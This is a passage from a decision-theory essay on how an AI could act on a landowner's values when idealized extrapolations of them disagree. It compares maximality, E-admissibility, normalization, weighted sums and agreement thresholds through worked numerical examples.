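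*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a 2026 competition entry on the same forum, objects that this conclusion relies on maximality. Suppose an action might prevent a group of beings from being tortured for life, and its expected effect ranges from preventing all the torture to adding a nanosecond of it. Maximality doesn't settle whether to act, however large the possible benefit. But slight evidence that raised the lower end of the range just above zero would make acting strictly better. The essay argues that it is implausible for a single outlying probability function to make this much difference, or for weak evidence to matter so much at one point and not at all elsewhere. It proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree, and that we should usually choose the option with more in its favor. One simple measure compares the midpoints of the two options'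 ranges of expected value.

In the comments, a defender of maximality replied that each function in the set is only one acceptable way to represent the evidence, so if the functions give different rankings of the options, the evidence does not settle which option is better, and counting the functions on each side adds no information. One of the competition's judges objected that the midpoint measure can reverse its ranking of two options when the same background consequences are added to both.

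The essay gives an example of such a reversal. On four probability functions, A is worth (1, −1, −1, −1) and B is worth (0, 0, 0, −2). The midpoint of A's range is 0 and that of B's is −1, so A ranks higher. Adding (−1, −1, 1, 1) to both makes A worth (0, −2, 0, 0) and B worth (−1, −1, 1, −1). The midpoints are now −1 and 0, so B ranks higher, although the difference between A and B on each function is the same as before. According to the essay, this may be acceptable because the background changes how good or bad the total outcome is expected to be. But it is a substantial drawback in a measure of which option is better, and in Mara's case midpoints are also meaningless until u1 and u2 share a scale.

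The essay's main worry is that maximality lets people do nothing when they ought to act. For Mara's AI, the more pressing worry is that maximality permits actions the AI ought not to take. If u2 ranks planting the woodland below leaving the land alone, that ranking doesn't make planting impermissible under maximality. It only keeps leaving the land alone from being ruled out because u1 ranks planting higher.

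### Adding a requirement of agreement

Both rules permit options without requiring the functions to agree, and they permit more when the functions disagree. Suppose the designers add a function u3 to Mara's set, from some odd but acceptable procedure, and it ranks a car park first. The car park becomes E-admissible and therefore maximal, however u1 and u2 rank it. In general, adding functions to the set never removes an option from either list, as long as dominance is strict. Under endorsement over the default, as we saw, adding functions can only remove options.

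De Bock interprets the options that remain as ones the decision maker has not rejected, which is weaker than choosing them. An AI that is meant to act only on agreement therefore needs a further condition. The obvious one is endorsement over the default. If *d* is the default, the combined rule permits

$$R(A)=\{x\in M(A):\ EU_u(x)>EU_u(d)\ \text{for every } u\in U\}.$$

To qualify, an option must be maximal and endorsed over the default. If no option qualifies, the AI follows the default. These are Bewley's two conditions, applied to values instead of beliefs. On Mara's land, mixed use is again the only option that meets both.

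With finitely many options, the combined rule always permits something if any option is endorsed. Suppose cleaning the well is endorsed but mixed use dominates it. Then mixed use is endorsed too, because every function ranks it above cleaning the well and cleaning the well above the default. We can repeat this step until we reach an endorsed option that nothing dominates. For the same reason, the AI can apply maximality and endorsement in either order and get the same result.

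The order does matter with E-admissibility. If the AI looks for E-admissible options among all five and then asks which are endorsed, it finds none and leaves the land alone, even though both Maras would prefer mixed use. If it first discards the options that are not endorsed, only cleaning the well and mixed use remain, and mixed use is better on both functions. Someone who accepts Levi's demand could reasonably apply it in this order, but the drawback is that the default then determines which options are compared.

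The combined rule has a stricter veto than the one the 2026 essay criticizes. If one function scores acting even slightly lower than not acting, maximality makes acting optional, but the combined rule forbids it. This is easier to accept when the AI can leave a decision to Mara than when doing nothing would let something terrible happen. The combined rule still ignores how large an option's advantages are, so it would permit both mixed use and a plan worth 3.1 on u1 and 0.1 on u2. The AI would need some other way to choose between them.

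Lotteries cause a more serious problem. If the AI may toss a coin between the woodland and the homes, the toss is endorsed over the default and dominates mixed use, so the combined rule permits the toss and forbids mixed use. Limiting the probability of a result that one function ranks below the default would exclude the toss, but the AI must apply that limit before it tests for maximality. Otherwise the toss would rule out mixed use, the limit would then rule out the toss, and the AI would again leave the land alone.

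## Mixtures and common scales: convexity and normalization

Under Levi's test for compromises, every weighted average of the competing evaluations is permissible. If Mara's AI used the same test, it would replace her admissible set with its convex hull, which contains u1, u2 and all their averages. But averaging adds numbers from different functions, each with an arbitrary zero and unit. We need to ask whether the averages belong in the set, and which decision rules give the same answer when the zeros and units change.

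### Whether an average of two extrapolations is admissible

The equal average of u1 and u2 gives the woodland and the homes 4 each and mixed use 3. Levi would include this function because it is a possible resolution of Mara's conflict. Someone torn between two values has not decided how to trade them off, and giving some weight to each is one way to decide. An AI that kept only u1 and u2 would be assuming that Mara had to give up one side entirely to resolve the conflict.

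The argument against admitting the average view is that no idealized Mara holds it. The admissible set contains the views that acceptable idealization procedures produce, and neither solitary reflection nor reflection with her family would make Mara equally happy with the woodland and the homes. The average is also not much of a compromise about the land, since it ranks both the woodland and the homes above mixed use.

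Levi's argument is weaker if one of the two functions is correct and the AI doesn't know which. An average may then describe the AI's uncertainty, but it is not a candidate for what Mara wants. The argument is stronger if u1 and u2 are both preferences that she may permissibly have, as on Rabinowicz's account of parity, because it would be odd if she could care only about wild nature or only about her relatives' housing but not about both. Designers could also look for an intermediate function directly, by specifying a procedure that alternates solitary reading with family conversation. If it produced something close to the average, that function would belong in the set without any general principle about averages.

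### What the hull changes

For two of the three rules, the dispute makes no difference. Let *v* be an average of functions *u*ᵢ in the set, with weights *w*ᵢ that are nonnegative and add up to 1. Because expected utility is linear,

$$EU_v(x)-EU_v(y)=\sum_i w_i\,\bigl[EU_{u_i}(x)-EU_{u_i}(y)\bigr].$$

If *x* dominates *y* on the original set, every bracket is positive, so *v* also ranks *x* higher. The converse also holds because the hull contains the original functions, so dominance is the same on both sets. Maximality and endorsement over the default depend only on dominance, so they don't change either.

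Taking the hull can change which options are E-admissible. Suppose a better design raises mixed use from (3, 3) to (5, 5). It is still not the best option on u1, where the woodland scores 10, or on u2, where the homes score 10. When u1 has weight *w*, the woodland is still worth 12*w* − 2 and the homes 10 − 12*w*. Mixed use is worth 5 at every weight, so it is the best option when *w* is strictly between 5/12 and 7/12, and ties for best at those limits. The improved plan is therefore E-admissible on the hull but not on the original set.

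An AI that uses the combined rule of maximality and endorsement can therefore leave the question of averages open. Someone who prefers E-admissibility has to answer it, and the compromise worth 9.9 to both Maras gives them a good practical reason to side with Levi.

### When the extrapolations also disagree about facts

So far, both Maras have used the same probabilities. Suppose instead that a contractor offers a plan that will produce the woodland if the next decade is wet and the homes if it is dry. The solitary Mara thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of a wet decade, and the Mara who reflected with her family thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. Each expects to get what she wants, so each gives the plan an expected utility of

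$$0.9\times10+0.1\times(-2)=8.8.$$

Both prefer the plan to mixed use at (5, 5). A compromise Mara could average their beliefs and their values separately. She would then think a wet decade is as likely as a dry one and give the woodland and the homes 4 each. The plan would be worth 4 to her, so she would prefer mixed use even though both of the others prefer the plan.

Different weights would not solve the problem. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that if two expected-utility maximizers have different probabilities and different utilities, but agree that at least one outcome is better than another, then any expected-utility maximizer who respects all their shared strict preferences must have the same preferences as one of them.

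We can see why from the contractor's plan. To respect every shared preference, a compromise must value each plan at a weighted sum of the two Maras' expected utilities. With equal weights, having the woodland only in a wet decade, and leaving the land alone otherwise, is worth

$$\tfrac12(0.9\times10)+\tfrac12(0.1\times(-2))=4.4.$$

Having it only in a dry decade is worth

$$\tfrac12(0.1\times10)+\tfrac12(0.9\times(-2))=-0.4.$$

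Nobody with one probability for each kind of weather and one value for the woodland could evaluate the two plans this way, because a positive value multiplied by a probability cannot be negative. With other positive weights, both results may have the same sign, but the ratio of the wet result to the dry one then differs between the woodland and the homes, whereas a single forecast would make those ratios equal.

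The theorem assumes that an outcome's value does not depend on the weather. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991) extends it to cases where value does vary in this way, as when the value of the woodland depends on the climate, and finds that compromises are possible only under very restrictive conditions. Averages are therefore more doubtful for people who differ in both beliefs and values than for people who differ only in beliefs. When Schervish and colleagues, including Levi, compared decision rules in 2003, they assumed a single utility function so that using averages would not be controversial.

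The agreement on the contractor's plan is suspect because it depends on the two Maras disagreeing about the chance of a wet decade. If both used the same probability *q*, the plan would be worth 12*q* − 2 on u1 and 10 − 12*q* on u2. The first is above 5 only if *q* is above 7/12, and the second only if *q* is below 5/12, so no shared forecast would lead both of them to prefer the plan to mixed use. An AI should therefore settle the forecast before it looks for agreement, as using a single probability function requires. Extrapolation is supposed to correct mistaken beliefs, so if the two Maras still disagreed this much about rainfall, that would be a sign that it had not finished. If a factual disagreement did survive, the AI should keep each Mara's beliefs together with her values and not average either.

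### Which rules need a common scale

If we change the zero and unit of a function *u*, we replace it with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) say that values that allow such changes are measured on an interval scale. We can compare differences on such a scale within one function but not between u1 and u2. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, notes more generally that a rule for combining rankings may not apply to rankings that lack the structure it uses.

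Dominance, maximality and E-admissibility compare options only within one value function at a time. Replacing a function *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* > 0, multiplies the difference between any two options by *a*, so it never reverses a comparison. All three rules therefore give the same results for any choice of zeros and units.

E-admissibility over the full hull needs a further step, because an average of rescaled functions has different values from an average of the originals. Suppose we replace each *u*ᵢ with *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ. Apart from a constant, which affects all options equally, an average of the new functions is

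$$\sum_i w_i a_i u_i = W\sum_i \frac{w_i a_i}{W}\,u_i,\qquad W=\sum_i w_i a_i.$$

A weighted average of the rescaled functions is a positive multiple of a weighted average of the original functions, so the two averages give the same ranking. Conversely, every average of the original functions gives the same ranking as some average of the rescaled ones. The rescaled hull therefore contains the same rankings as the original hull, under different weights.

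For example, multiplying u1 by 10 changes the range of weights on u1 at which the improved mixed use is best from between 5/12 and 7/12 to between 1/15 and 7/57. The improved mixed use remains E-admissible over the hull because it is still best at some weights. But an AI that considered only equal weights would choose it before the change and plant the woodland after. The AI therefore needs a common scale only if it selects one average instead of including them all.

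Several other well-known rules compare numbers across functions. The examples below use the original value of mixed use, (3, 3).

Under interval dominance, one option beats another if its lowest expected utility across the utility functions is higher than the other's highest. Mixed use beats cleaning the well because its lowest value is 3 and the highest value of cleaning the well is 2. If we add 5 to every value on u2, mixed use becomes (3, 8) and cleaning the well becomes (2, 7). The lowest value of mixed use is now below the highest value of cleaning the well, so interval dominance no longer ranks them. It also no longer rules out any of Mara's five options, although her preferences have not changed.

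Maximin selects the option with the highest worst value. In Mara's table, it selects mixed use, whose worst value is 3. If we add 6 to every value on u2, the woodland becomes (10, 4), and maximin selects it instead. Γ-maximin, the version for sets of probabilities, avoids this problem because all its values come from one utility function.

The default is a natural zero, and Mara's table already assigns 0 to leaving the land alone on both functions. But a shared zero is not enough, because maximin's choice can still change when one function is rescaled. Suppose the AI must choose between mixed use, worth (3, 3), and the lodge for visiting relatives, worth (1, 6). Maximin selects mixed use, whose lower value is 3, over the lodge, whose lower value is 1. If we multiply u1 by 10, mixed use becomes (30, 3) and the lodge becomes (10, 6), so maximin selects the lodge.

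An option's regret on a function is the difference between the highest value available on that function and the option's own value. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret across the functions is smallest.

| Option | Regret on u1 | Regret on u2 | Largest regret | Largest regret if u1 is multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean the well | 8 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
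| Mixed use | 7 | 7 | 7 | 70 |
| Woodland | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Homes for relatives | 12 | 0 | 12 | 120 |

On the original numbers, minimax regret selects mixed use, whose largest regret is 7, compared with 12 for either the woodland or the homes. After the multiplication, it selects the woodland. Moving a scale's zero point doesn't affect the choice, because it raises or lowers every option's value on that scale by the same amount.

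The ranking given by a weighted sum also depends on the values' units but not on their zeros. With equal weights, the woodland and the homes tie for first place, and multiplying u1 by 10 breaks the tie in favor of the woodland. *A fungibility theorem* nonetheless defends weighted sums, using a result it credits to Stuart Armstrong. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. If mixtures of policies are available, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some sum of the values with nonnegative weights. Someone who cares about several things and doesn't want to waste opportunities therefore seems to have a reason to adopt a weighted sum.

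But the theorem doesn't identify the weights, and in the comments a critic objected that one decision procedure may need different weights for different sets of options. For example, if mixed use is worth (5, 5), maximin selects it, and a weighted sum does the same only if the weight on u1 is between 5/12 and 7/12. If the only options are (9, 1) and (1.5, 1.5), maximin selects the second, which requires a weight on u1 of at most 1/16. A defender replied that someone with probabilities for the choices they will face can treat the procedure as one large policy, to which a single set of weights applies. The critic pointed out that different probabilities would lead to different weights. Either way, someone still has to decide how to trade u1 against u2.

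### Range and variance normalization

If the functions have no common scale, designers can adopt one by convention. Range normalization sets the worst option on each function to 0 and the best to 1:

$$u'(x)=\frac{u(x)-\min u}{\max u-\min u}.$$

Ted Lockhart proposed a rule of this kind for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct, arguing that it treats the theories fairly. As MacAskill and colleagues recount, Andrew Sepielli objected that the choice of range is arbitrary, since one could just as well fix the distance between the best option and the average one. Sen had made a similar objection in social choice theory, pointing out that one could instead set the worst option to 0 and make the utilities of all the options add up to 1, which treats people just as symmetrically.

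Variance normalization subtracts the mean value of the options and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values are spread. MacAskill and colleagues defend it in a chapter based on a paper by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. They argue that range normalization gives too much influence to theories that put almost every option at one of two extremes. Suppose Sophie has 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion people forced to live in agony. If she normalizes by range over all possible options, a lie is as bad on the first theory as that outcome is on the second. She must then refuse to lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. Variance normalization reduces the gap between the absolutist theory's extremes because so many of its options lie at them.

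MacAskill and colleagues want each theory to have "equal say", apart from differences in credence, and they define this in two ways. In the first, we treat each function as a point whose coordinates are its values for the options. Functions that value all options equally lie along a line and can't affect any choice, so a function's distance from that line measures its influence. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Under the second definition, theories have equal say if a small increase in someone's credence in any one of them improves the expected result by the same amount, as measured by that theory. We take this expectation before we know how credence will be divided among the theories. Both definitions lead to variance normalization.

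On Mara's table, the two conventions agree. The functions contain the same five numbers in a different order, so each has a range of 12 and a standard deviation of about 4.1. Either convention would cancel the multiplication of u1 by 10, and minimax regret would again select mixed use.

MacAskill and colleagues offer normalization as a way to reach a decision when theories cannot be compared. They do not claim that it measures how much is at stake on each theory. If Mara's extrapolations could be compared, and the Mara who reflected with her family hardly cared what happened to the land, scaling up her weak preferences to match the other Mara's would misrepresent them both.

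### Dependence on the menu

Suppose someone suggests another option, paving the land, worth (−50, −2). Leaving the land alone dominates paving, so the AI would never choose to pave. But adding this option increases the range of u1 from 12 to 60 and leaves the range of u2 at 12. Under range normalization, the three leading options now have the following regrets.

| Option | Regret on u1 | Regret on u2 | Largest regret |
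|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed use | 7/60 | 7/12 | 0.58 |
| Woodland | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Homes for relatives | 12/60 | 0 | 0.20 |

The minimax regret choice changes from mixed use to the homes, although neither Mara has changed her mind. Variance normalization produces the same switch, because paving also raises the standard deviation of u1 from about 4 to about 20.

One could instead normalize over all conceivable options, so that a new suggestion would not affect the normalization. MacAskill and colleagues, following Sen, call this the broad approach, and call normalizing over the available options the narrow approach. They tentatively prefer the narrow approach, partly because nobody could survey all conceivable options well enough to calculate a mean or a standard deviation. They acknowledge that it violates contraction consistency, the requirement that removing options the rule would not choose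 leaves its choice unchanged. In elections, a violation gives voters an opportunity to misreport their preferences, but MacAskill and colleagues point out that moral theories cannot misreport.

This reply is less reassuring for Mara's AI. Her extrapolations cannot misreport their preferences, but people can still manipulate the menu. Relatives who wanted the homes could submit a plan to pave the land, knowing that the AI would reject it but that including it on the menu would reduce the influence of u1.

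Variance normalization also depends on how finely the menu divides the options. If the AI lists oak, birch, pine and beech woods separately, each worth (10, −2), the standard deviation of u1 rises to about 4.8 and that of u2 falls to about 3.9. The woodland and the homes had tied on an equally weighted sum, which now favors the homes. MacAskill and colleagues would prevent this by giving each option a size, so that the four woods together count as much as the single woodland did. This works for obvious duplicates, but someone must also decide how large an option mixed use is compared with the woodland.

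The most serious objection is that normalizing each menu separately can lead to a plan that every function ranks below an alternative. Gustafsson (2022) raises it in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* against several rules that avoid comparing values across theories, including variance normalization. In his opening case, a person's credences change as they learn, but a change in the menu is enough to cause the problem. Suppose the AI will toss a coin and then choose from one of these menus.

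| | Options besides leaving the land alone |
|---|---|
| Heads | (−5, 1) and (−50, −2) |
| Tails | (1, −5) and (−2, −50) |

After heads, range normalization divides u1 by 50 and u2 by 3. The AI then chooses the option worth (−5, 1), because its equally weighted sum exceeds that of leaving the land alone by 1/3 − 1/10. After tails, the AI chooses (1, −5) for the same reason. Before the toss, this plan has an expected utility of −2 on both functions, and both Maras would prefer a plan to leave the land alone however the coin lands. Variance normalization leads to the same two choices. With a fixed exchange rate and positive weights, maximizing a weighted sum could not select a plan that both functions rank below another available plan.

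### Whether one person has a natural scale

A fixed exchange rate needs some basis. Gustafsson points out that we can exchange two national currencies without converting them into an international one. Likewise, we can compare two theories with a non-arbitrary exchange rate between them, without an overarching scale of value. He doubts that rival moral theories have such a rate, but extrapolations of the same person's values may be more likely to have one.

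Both Maras begin as the present Mara, and reflection presumably leaves many of her concerns unchanged. If neither Mara has changed her mind about how bad a week of toothache is, we could use it as the unit on both functions. Two strangers have no such shared history. Each Mara could also remember what she used to care about and judge whether the land matters to her more or less than it did. Her memory may be unreliable, and neither Mara remembers the other's years of reflection, but each could compare herself with the same earlier person.

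Different shared units can give different exchange rates between theories. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. Both theories hold that saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving the second might serve as a shared unit. Suppose also that the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If both women are 16, saving the second is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian. If both are 64, it is worth about 0.5 to the prioritarian and still 9 to the utilitarian, so the exchange rate nearly doubles.

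The same thing could happen with Mara. Suppose mixed use were worth (3, 6), while cleaning the well was still worth (2, 2). If we assume that the clean well matters equally to both Maras, the present units are correct, and minimax regret selects mixed use, with a largest regret of 7. If we instead assume that mixed use matters equally to both, we have to double u1. The largest regret of mixed use is then 14, and minimax regret selects the woodland, whose largest regret is 12. To choose between these assumptions, the AI would have to know which of Mara's concerns reflection had left unchanged, and the two utility functions don't contain that information.

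Sometimes a rough exchange rate is enough. With mixed use at its original value of (3, 3), minimax regret selects it if one unit of u1 is worth between 7/12 and 12/7 units of u2. If toothache, money and the clean well all gave rates between 0.8 and 1.3, the AI would not have to choose between these yardsticks. If they gave rates ranging from 0.5 to 2, minimax regret would select different options at different rates, and the AI would have to fall back on rules that need no common scale.

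## Weighting idealizations by plausibility

If toothache, money and the clean well all gave roughly the same exchange rate between u1 and u2, the AI could add the two functions' numbers together. It could then drop the demand for agreement, give each idealization a weight for its plausibility, and choose the option with the highest weighted sum:

$$V(a)=\sum_i w_i\,EU_{u_i}(a).$$

MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct, provided that the theories' values can be measured in the same unit. The weights are the person's credences in the theories. If u1 has a weight of 0.6 and u2 has 0.4, the woodland scores 5.2, mixed use 3, the homes 2.8, cleaning the well 2 and leaving the land alone 0. The AI therefore plants the woodland, although it scores lower than leaving the land alone under u2.

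The rule sometimes favors a compromise over the extremes. MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) describes a doctor, Susan, whose patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. One drug cures the first condition but kills a patient who has the second, another does the reverse, and a third almost cures either. If a complete cure is worth 100, death 0 and the near-cure 99, the expected values are 50, 50 and 99. Susan should choose the third drug, even though it is best for neither condition. MacAskill argues that the same reasoning applies when she is unsure what is valuable.

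MacAskill and colleagues give an example closer to Mara's. Rebecca doesn't know whether a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realization, and they think she should choose a life that has almost as much of each as she could get. Mixed use loses on Mara's land because it is a much poorer compromise. At these weights, it would need to be worth more than 5.2 on both functions to win.

But Rebecca is choosing her own life, and Mara could likewise gamble with her own land. An AI that plants the woodland gambles on Mara's behalf, so we need to know what the 0.6 measures and whether it entitles the AI to take that gamble.

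### What the weights could mean

A function's weight can be the probability that it is correct, if one of the functions is, or the frequency with which reflection produces it, if reflection is a chance process. Both interpretations give a reason to multiply weights by utilities, but we learn little about Mara from a frequency that the designers chose.

If nothing makes either function correct, the weight can only be something like a degree of authority, meaning how much say a procedure should have about Mara's values. It is less clear why we should multiply utilities by authority. Suppose Mara's will names her sister to manage the land and her cousin as a substitute. The cousin has less authority, but this means he decides only if the sister is unavailable, not that he gets a smaller share of each decision. Someone who prefers a weighted sum needs an argument that authority works by averaging.

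Mara is the most natural source of weights. She may already trust her judgment more after time alone than after a family discussion. But this gives the AI only a ranking, since she probably couldn't say whether the weight should be 0.6 or 0.8.

The AI could also test each procedure by checking how often it predicts what Mara thought after reflecting on her past decisions. But if she usually reflected with her family, the test will favor the procedure that imitates family discussion. The test measures how well each procedure matches her habits, but the weights were supposed to help settle whether those habits are the right guide.

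Even if every acceptable procedure gets the same weight, the result depends on how the designers count procedures. If they list conversations with Mara's parents, siblings and children separately, and all three produce u2, then u1 has a weight of only 0.25, and the homes score 7 while the woodland scores 1. If they list three reading orders that all produce u1, and only one kind of conversation, the scores are reversed.

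MacAskill and colleagues raise a similar problem for the rule of following one's most plausible theory. Someone with 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a rival follows utilitarianism. If they then notice that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and give each 30 per cent, the rival becomes the most plausible theory, even when both versions give the same advice. A weighted sum avoids this problem only if the versions divide the original weight between them.

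### Whether one weight is enough

A procedure may be a good guide to some of Mara's concerns and a poor guide to others. The decision theorist Brian Hill discusses this problem for experts' beliefs in *Confidence, aggregation and decision* (2026). In his example, Laura and Ray sit on a central bank committee considering a rise in interest rates. Laura, a labor market specialist, thinks the rise has a 90 per cent chance of doing little harm to the labor market and a 10 per cent chance of doing little harm to real estate. Ray, a real estate specialist, has the opposite figures. Each puts the chance that both sectors will suffer little harm at 9 per cent.

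Any weighted average of the two experts' beliefs also gives 9 per cent. But if the committee trusted each expert on their own subject and treated the two effects as independent, it would get 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Hill calls the experts' agreement spurious because each reaches the low figure by being pessimistic about the other's field. Unanimity rules also accept the 9 per cent, so they have the same defect.

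Mara's extrapolations could have similar strengths. Suppose solitary reflection is the better guide to what she thinks about nature, and family reflection to what she wants for her relatives. If these two concerns add together, her numbers might break down as follows.

| Option | u1: nature | u1: relatives | u2: nature | u2: relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodland | 10 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Homes for relatives | −3 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

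Using u1 for nature and u2 for relatives makes the woodland worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the homes worth −3 + 10 = 7. No weighting of u1 and u2 can give this result, because the weighted scores of the woodland and the homes always add up to 8, and these add up to 14. To trust each procedure where it is most reliable, the AI would need Mara's reasons as well as her utilities.

### Whether precise weights are arbitrary

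The AI plants the woodland on Mara's land at any weight on u1 above 0.5, so it doesn't matter here that nobody could defend 0.6 against 0.59. MacAskill and colleagues say that their theory doesn't depend on exact credences and would work with imprecise ones. But small differences become a problem near 0.5, because the AI plants the woodland at 0.51 and builds the homes at 0.49.

A single number also leaves out how good the evidence for it is. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, compares two urns of black and white balls. Someone has seen a million draws from the first, half of them black, and knows nothing about the mix in the second. They may think black has a 50 per cent chance in each urn, but it seems reasonable to prefer betting on the first. Hill also imagines two patients who each have a two-thirds chance of a disease. All the tests support this figure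 for one patient, while for the other the evidence conflicts and the figure is only the doctor's best guess. A doctor might reasonably be more cautious about invasive treatment for the second patient. Mara's 0.6 might likewise rest on years of evidence about how she reflects or on one designer's hunch, and the weighted sum recommends the woodland either way.

### Outliers

Suppose the set gains a third function, u3, from a barely acceptable procedure with a plausibility of 0.01. This function rates mixed use at −1 and the default, leaving the land alone, at 0. Without weights, u3 counts as much as any other function, so mixed use is no longer endorsed over the default. In a weighted sum, u3 would only lower the score of mixed use from 3 to 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 = 2.96.

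Now suppose u3 instead assigns 10,000 to the woodland and 0 to everything else. This doesn't affect an unweighted test for agreement, because the woodland still scores below the default on u2. In the weighted sum, however, u3 has a weight of 0.01 and so adds 100 to the woodland's score. If u1 has a weight of 0.3 and u2 has 0.69, the homes score 6.3, while the woodland scores 1.62 without u3 and 101.62 with it. If u1 and u2 kept the same relative weights, the plausibility of u3 would have to fall below about one in 2,100 for the homes to outscore the woodland again.

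Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Normalization would shrink u3's 10,000, but it would misrepresent u3 if that number really is on the same scale as the others. An implausible function can block an option over a small loss under unanimity, or dominate the weighted sum if its stakes are enormous. Designers could exclude some outliers from the set, and they might also change the rule.

### Agreement above a threshold

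One alternative is to require agreement among functions that carry most of the weight. If *d* is the default, an option *x* passes when

$$\sum_{i:\,EU_{u_i}(x)>EU_{u_i}(d)} w_i\ \ge\ \tau,$$

where τ is the required share. Let τ be 0.95, and let u1, u2 and u3 have weights of 0.594, 0.396 and 0.01. When u3 rates mixed use at −1, mixed use still passes, with 99 per cent of the weight. When u3 rates the woodland at 10,000, the woodland has the support of u1 and u3, which is only 60.4 per cent, so it fails. The threshold handles both outliers and, like dominance, needs no common scale.

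But it also ignores how low an option scores on the functions it overrules. If some drainage works score −1,000 on a function with a weight of 0.04 because they would disturb the family grave, the works can still pass.

A series of approved changes can be worse than doing nothing on every function in the set. Suppose there are ten functions, each with a weight of 0.1, and ten proposed changes to the land. Each function rates nine changes at 1 and one at −10, and the −10 falls on a different change for each function. With τ at 0.9, every change passes. If values are additive, an AI that makes all ten changes scores 9 − 10 = −1 on every function. A weighted sum would reject each change, because its score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Unanimity would also reject each change, and it could never approve a series with this result, because changes that are each an improvement on every function add up to an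 improvement on every function.

Using the threshold to compare options with each other can also rule out every option. Suppose twenty equally weighted functions rank twenty options in the same circular order, but each starts from a different option. Each option then ranks above the next in nineteen of the twenty functions, or 95 per cent of the weight, and the last ranks above the first by the same margin. An AI that rejected any option with a rival preferred by 95 per cent of the weight would reject all twenty, which could not happen under strict dominance because it cannot produce such a circle.

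With a threshold, the AI thus promises to act when a large majority of Mara's admissible extrapolations agree, rather than only when they all do. Mara might accept that, but the AI could no longer tell her that none of them preferred doing nothing.

### A range of weights

If a precise weight seems arbitrary, the AI could use a set of weightings, *W*, and treat one option as better than another only if it has the higher weighted sum on every weighting in *W*. Suppose the weight on u1 may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The woodland and the homes then each score between 2.8 and 5.2, depending on the weight, and mixed use scores 3. All three beat the default at every weight in the range, but none beats another at every weight, so the combined rule of maximality and endorsement permits all three.

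The range solves the problem of the boundary at 0.5, but it still permits the woodland even though it scores negatively on u2. The woodland loses its endorsement only if the range extends down to a weight of 1/6 on u1, where the woodland's score is 0. The homes lose theirs only if the range extends up to 5/6. If *W* contains every possible weighting, an option must again be endorsed by every function. Any smaller set can let gains on one function outweigh losses on another, which requires measuring the functions on a common scale.

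*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) offers finer measures of support. It works with sets of probabilities, but we can replace the probabilities with weights on u1 and u2. On the first measure, an option is Eε-admissible if we can find, for each rival, a weighting on which the option does at least as well, with all these weightings within a distance ε of each other. When ε is 0 this is E-admissibility, and when ε is large enough it is maximality.

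Let *W* contain every weighting, and measure the distance between two weightings by adding the absolute differences between their weights. Mixed use does at least as well as the woodland when u1 has weight at most 5/12, and at least as well as the homes when u1 has weight at least 7/12. The closest two weightings that meet these respective conditions differ by 1/6 on each of u1 and u2, so mixed use is Eε-admissible once ε reaches 1/3.

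The half-planted woodland worth (3.1, −1.9), which maximality also permits, does at least as well as mixed use only when u1 has a weight of 0.98 or more, and at least as well as the full woodland only when that weight is 1/70 or less. It therefore needs an ε of about 1.93, when the greatest possible distance is 2. This measure indicates how much worse a choice the half-planted woodland is, which maximality cannot do. Jansen and colleagues use it in a similar way to choose between two cautious options with the same guaranteed expected value, one of which passes at an ε of 0.2 while the other still fails at 0.3.

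Their other two measures apply to options that are already E-admissible. The maximal extent is the greatest distance between two weightings on which an option is best, measured by the largest difference in any one weight. The uniform extent is half the width of the largest cube-like region of weightings on which the option is best. With two functions, the uniform extent is half the maximal extent. With three or more, the weightings on which an option is best may form a long, very narrow strip, so that its maximal extent is large and its uniform extent is small.

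Suppose mixed use has been improved to (5, 5). If every weighting is allowed, its maximal extent is 1/6, compared with 5/12 each for the woodland and the homes. If the weight on u1 must be between 0.4 and 0.6, mixed use still has 1/6, but the other two have only 1/60 each. The range of weights the designers allow therefore determines which option appears to have the most support.

None of these measures compares options with the default, so they cannot replace the requirement of endorsement. With the original numbers and every weighting allowed, the woodland and the homes both have a maximal extent of 1/2, but the woodland still scores lower on u2 than leaving the land alone. The measures could help an AI compare options that already meet the endorsement requirement.

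### More agreement for higher stakes

An outlying extrapolation that should not stop the AI from cleaning a well might still be a good reason not to do something permanent. In *Confidence and decision* (2013), Brian Hill proposes that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence someone needs in a probability judgment before using it. He represents confidence by nested sets of probability functions. The smallest set contains the most plausible functions, and each larger set adds less plausible ones. Higher stakes call for a larger set, and a judgment counts only if it holds for every function in the set. In his 2018 paper, Hill compares this to consulting a few leading scientists on a minor question and the entire scientific community on a major one.

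*Confidence in preferences* (Hill 2012) applies the idea to values. Each set now contains rankings of the options, and a person may choose an option only if every ranking in the set places it at least as high as every alternative. If no option qualifies, they defer the decision, as a secretary might leave an unusual request for her boss. Hill proves that if a rule of this kind, using one fixed set, always permits some choice, then a single ranking can represent it. So an agent who requires this much agreement among different rankings must sometimes defer.

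This standard is too strict for Mara's AI, since her two functions already disagree about which option is best. But we can keep the nested sets and require only endorsement over the default. If *D*(*s*) is the set for decisions with stakes *s*, the AI may choose *x* only if

$$EU_u(x)>EU_u(d)\ \text{ for every } u\in D(s),$$

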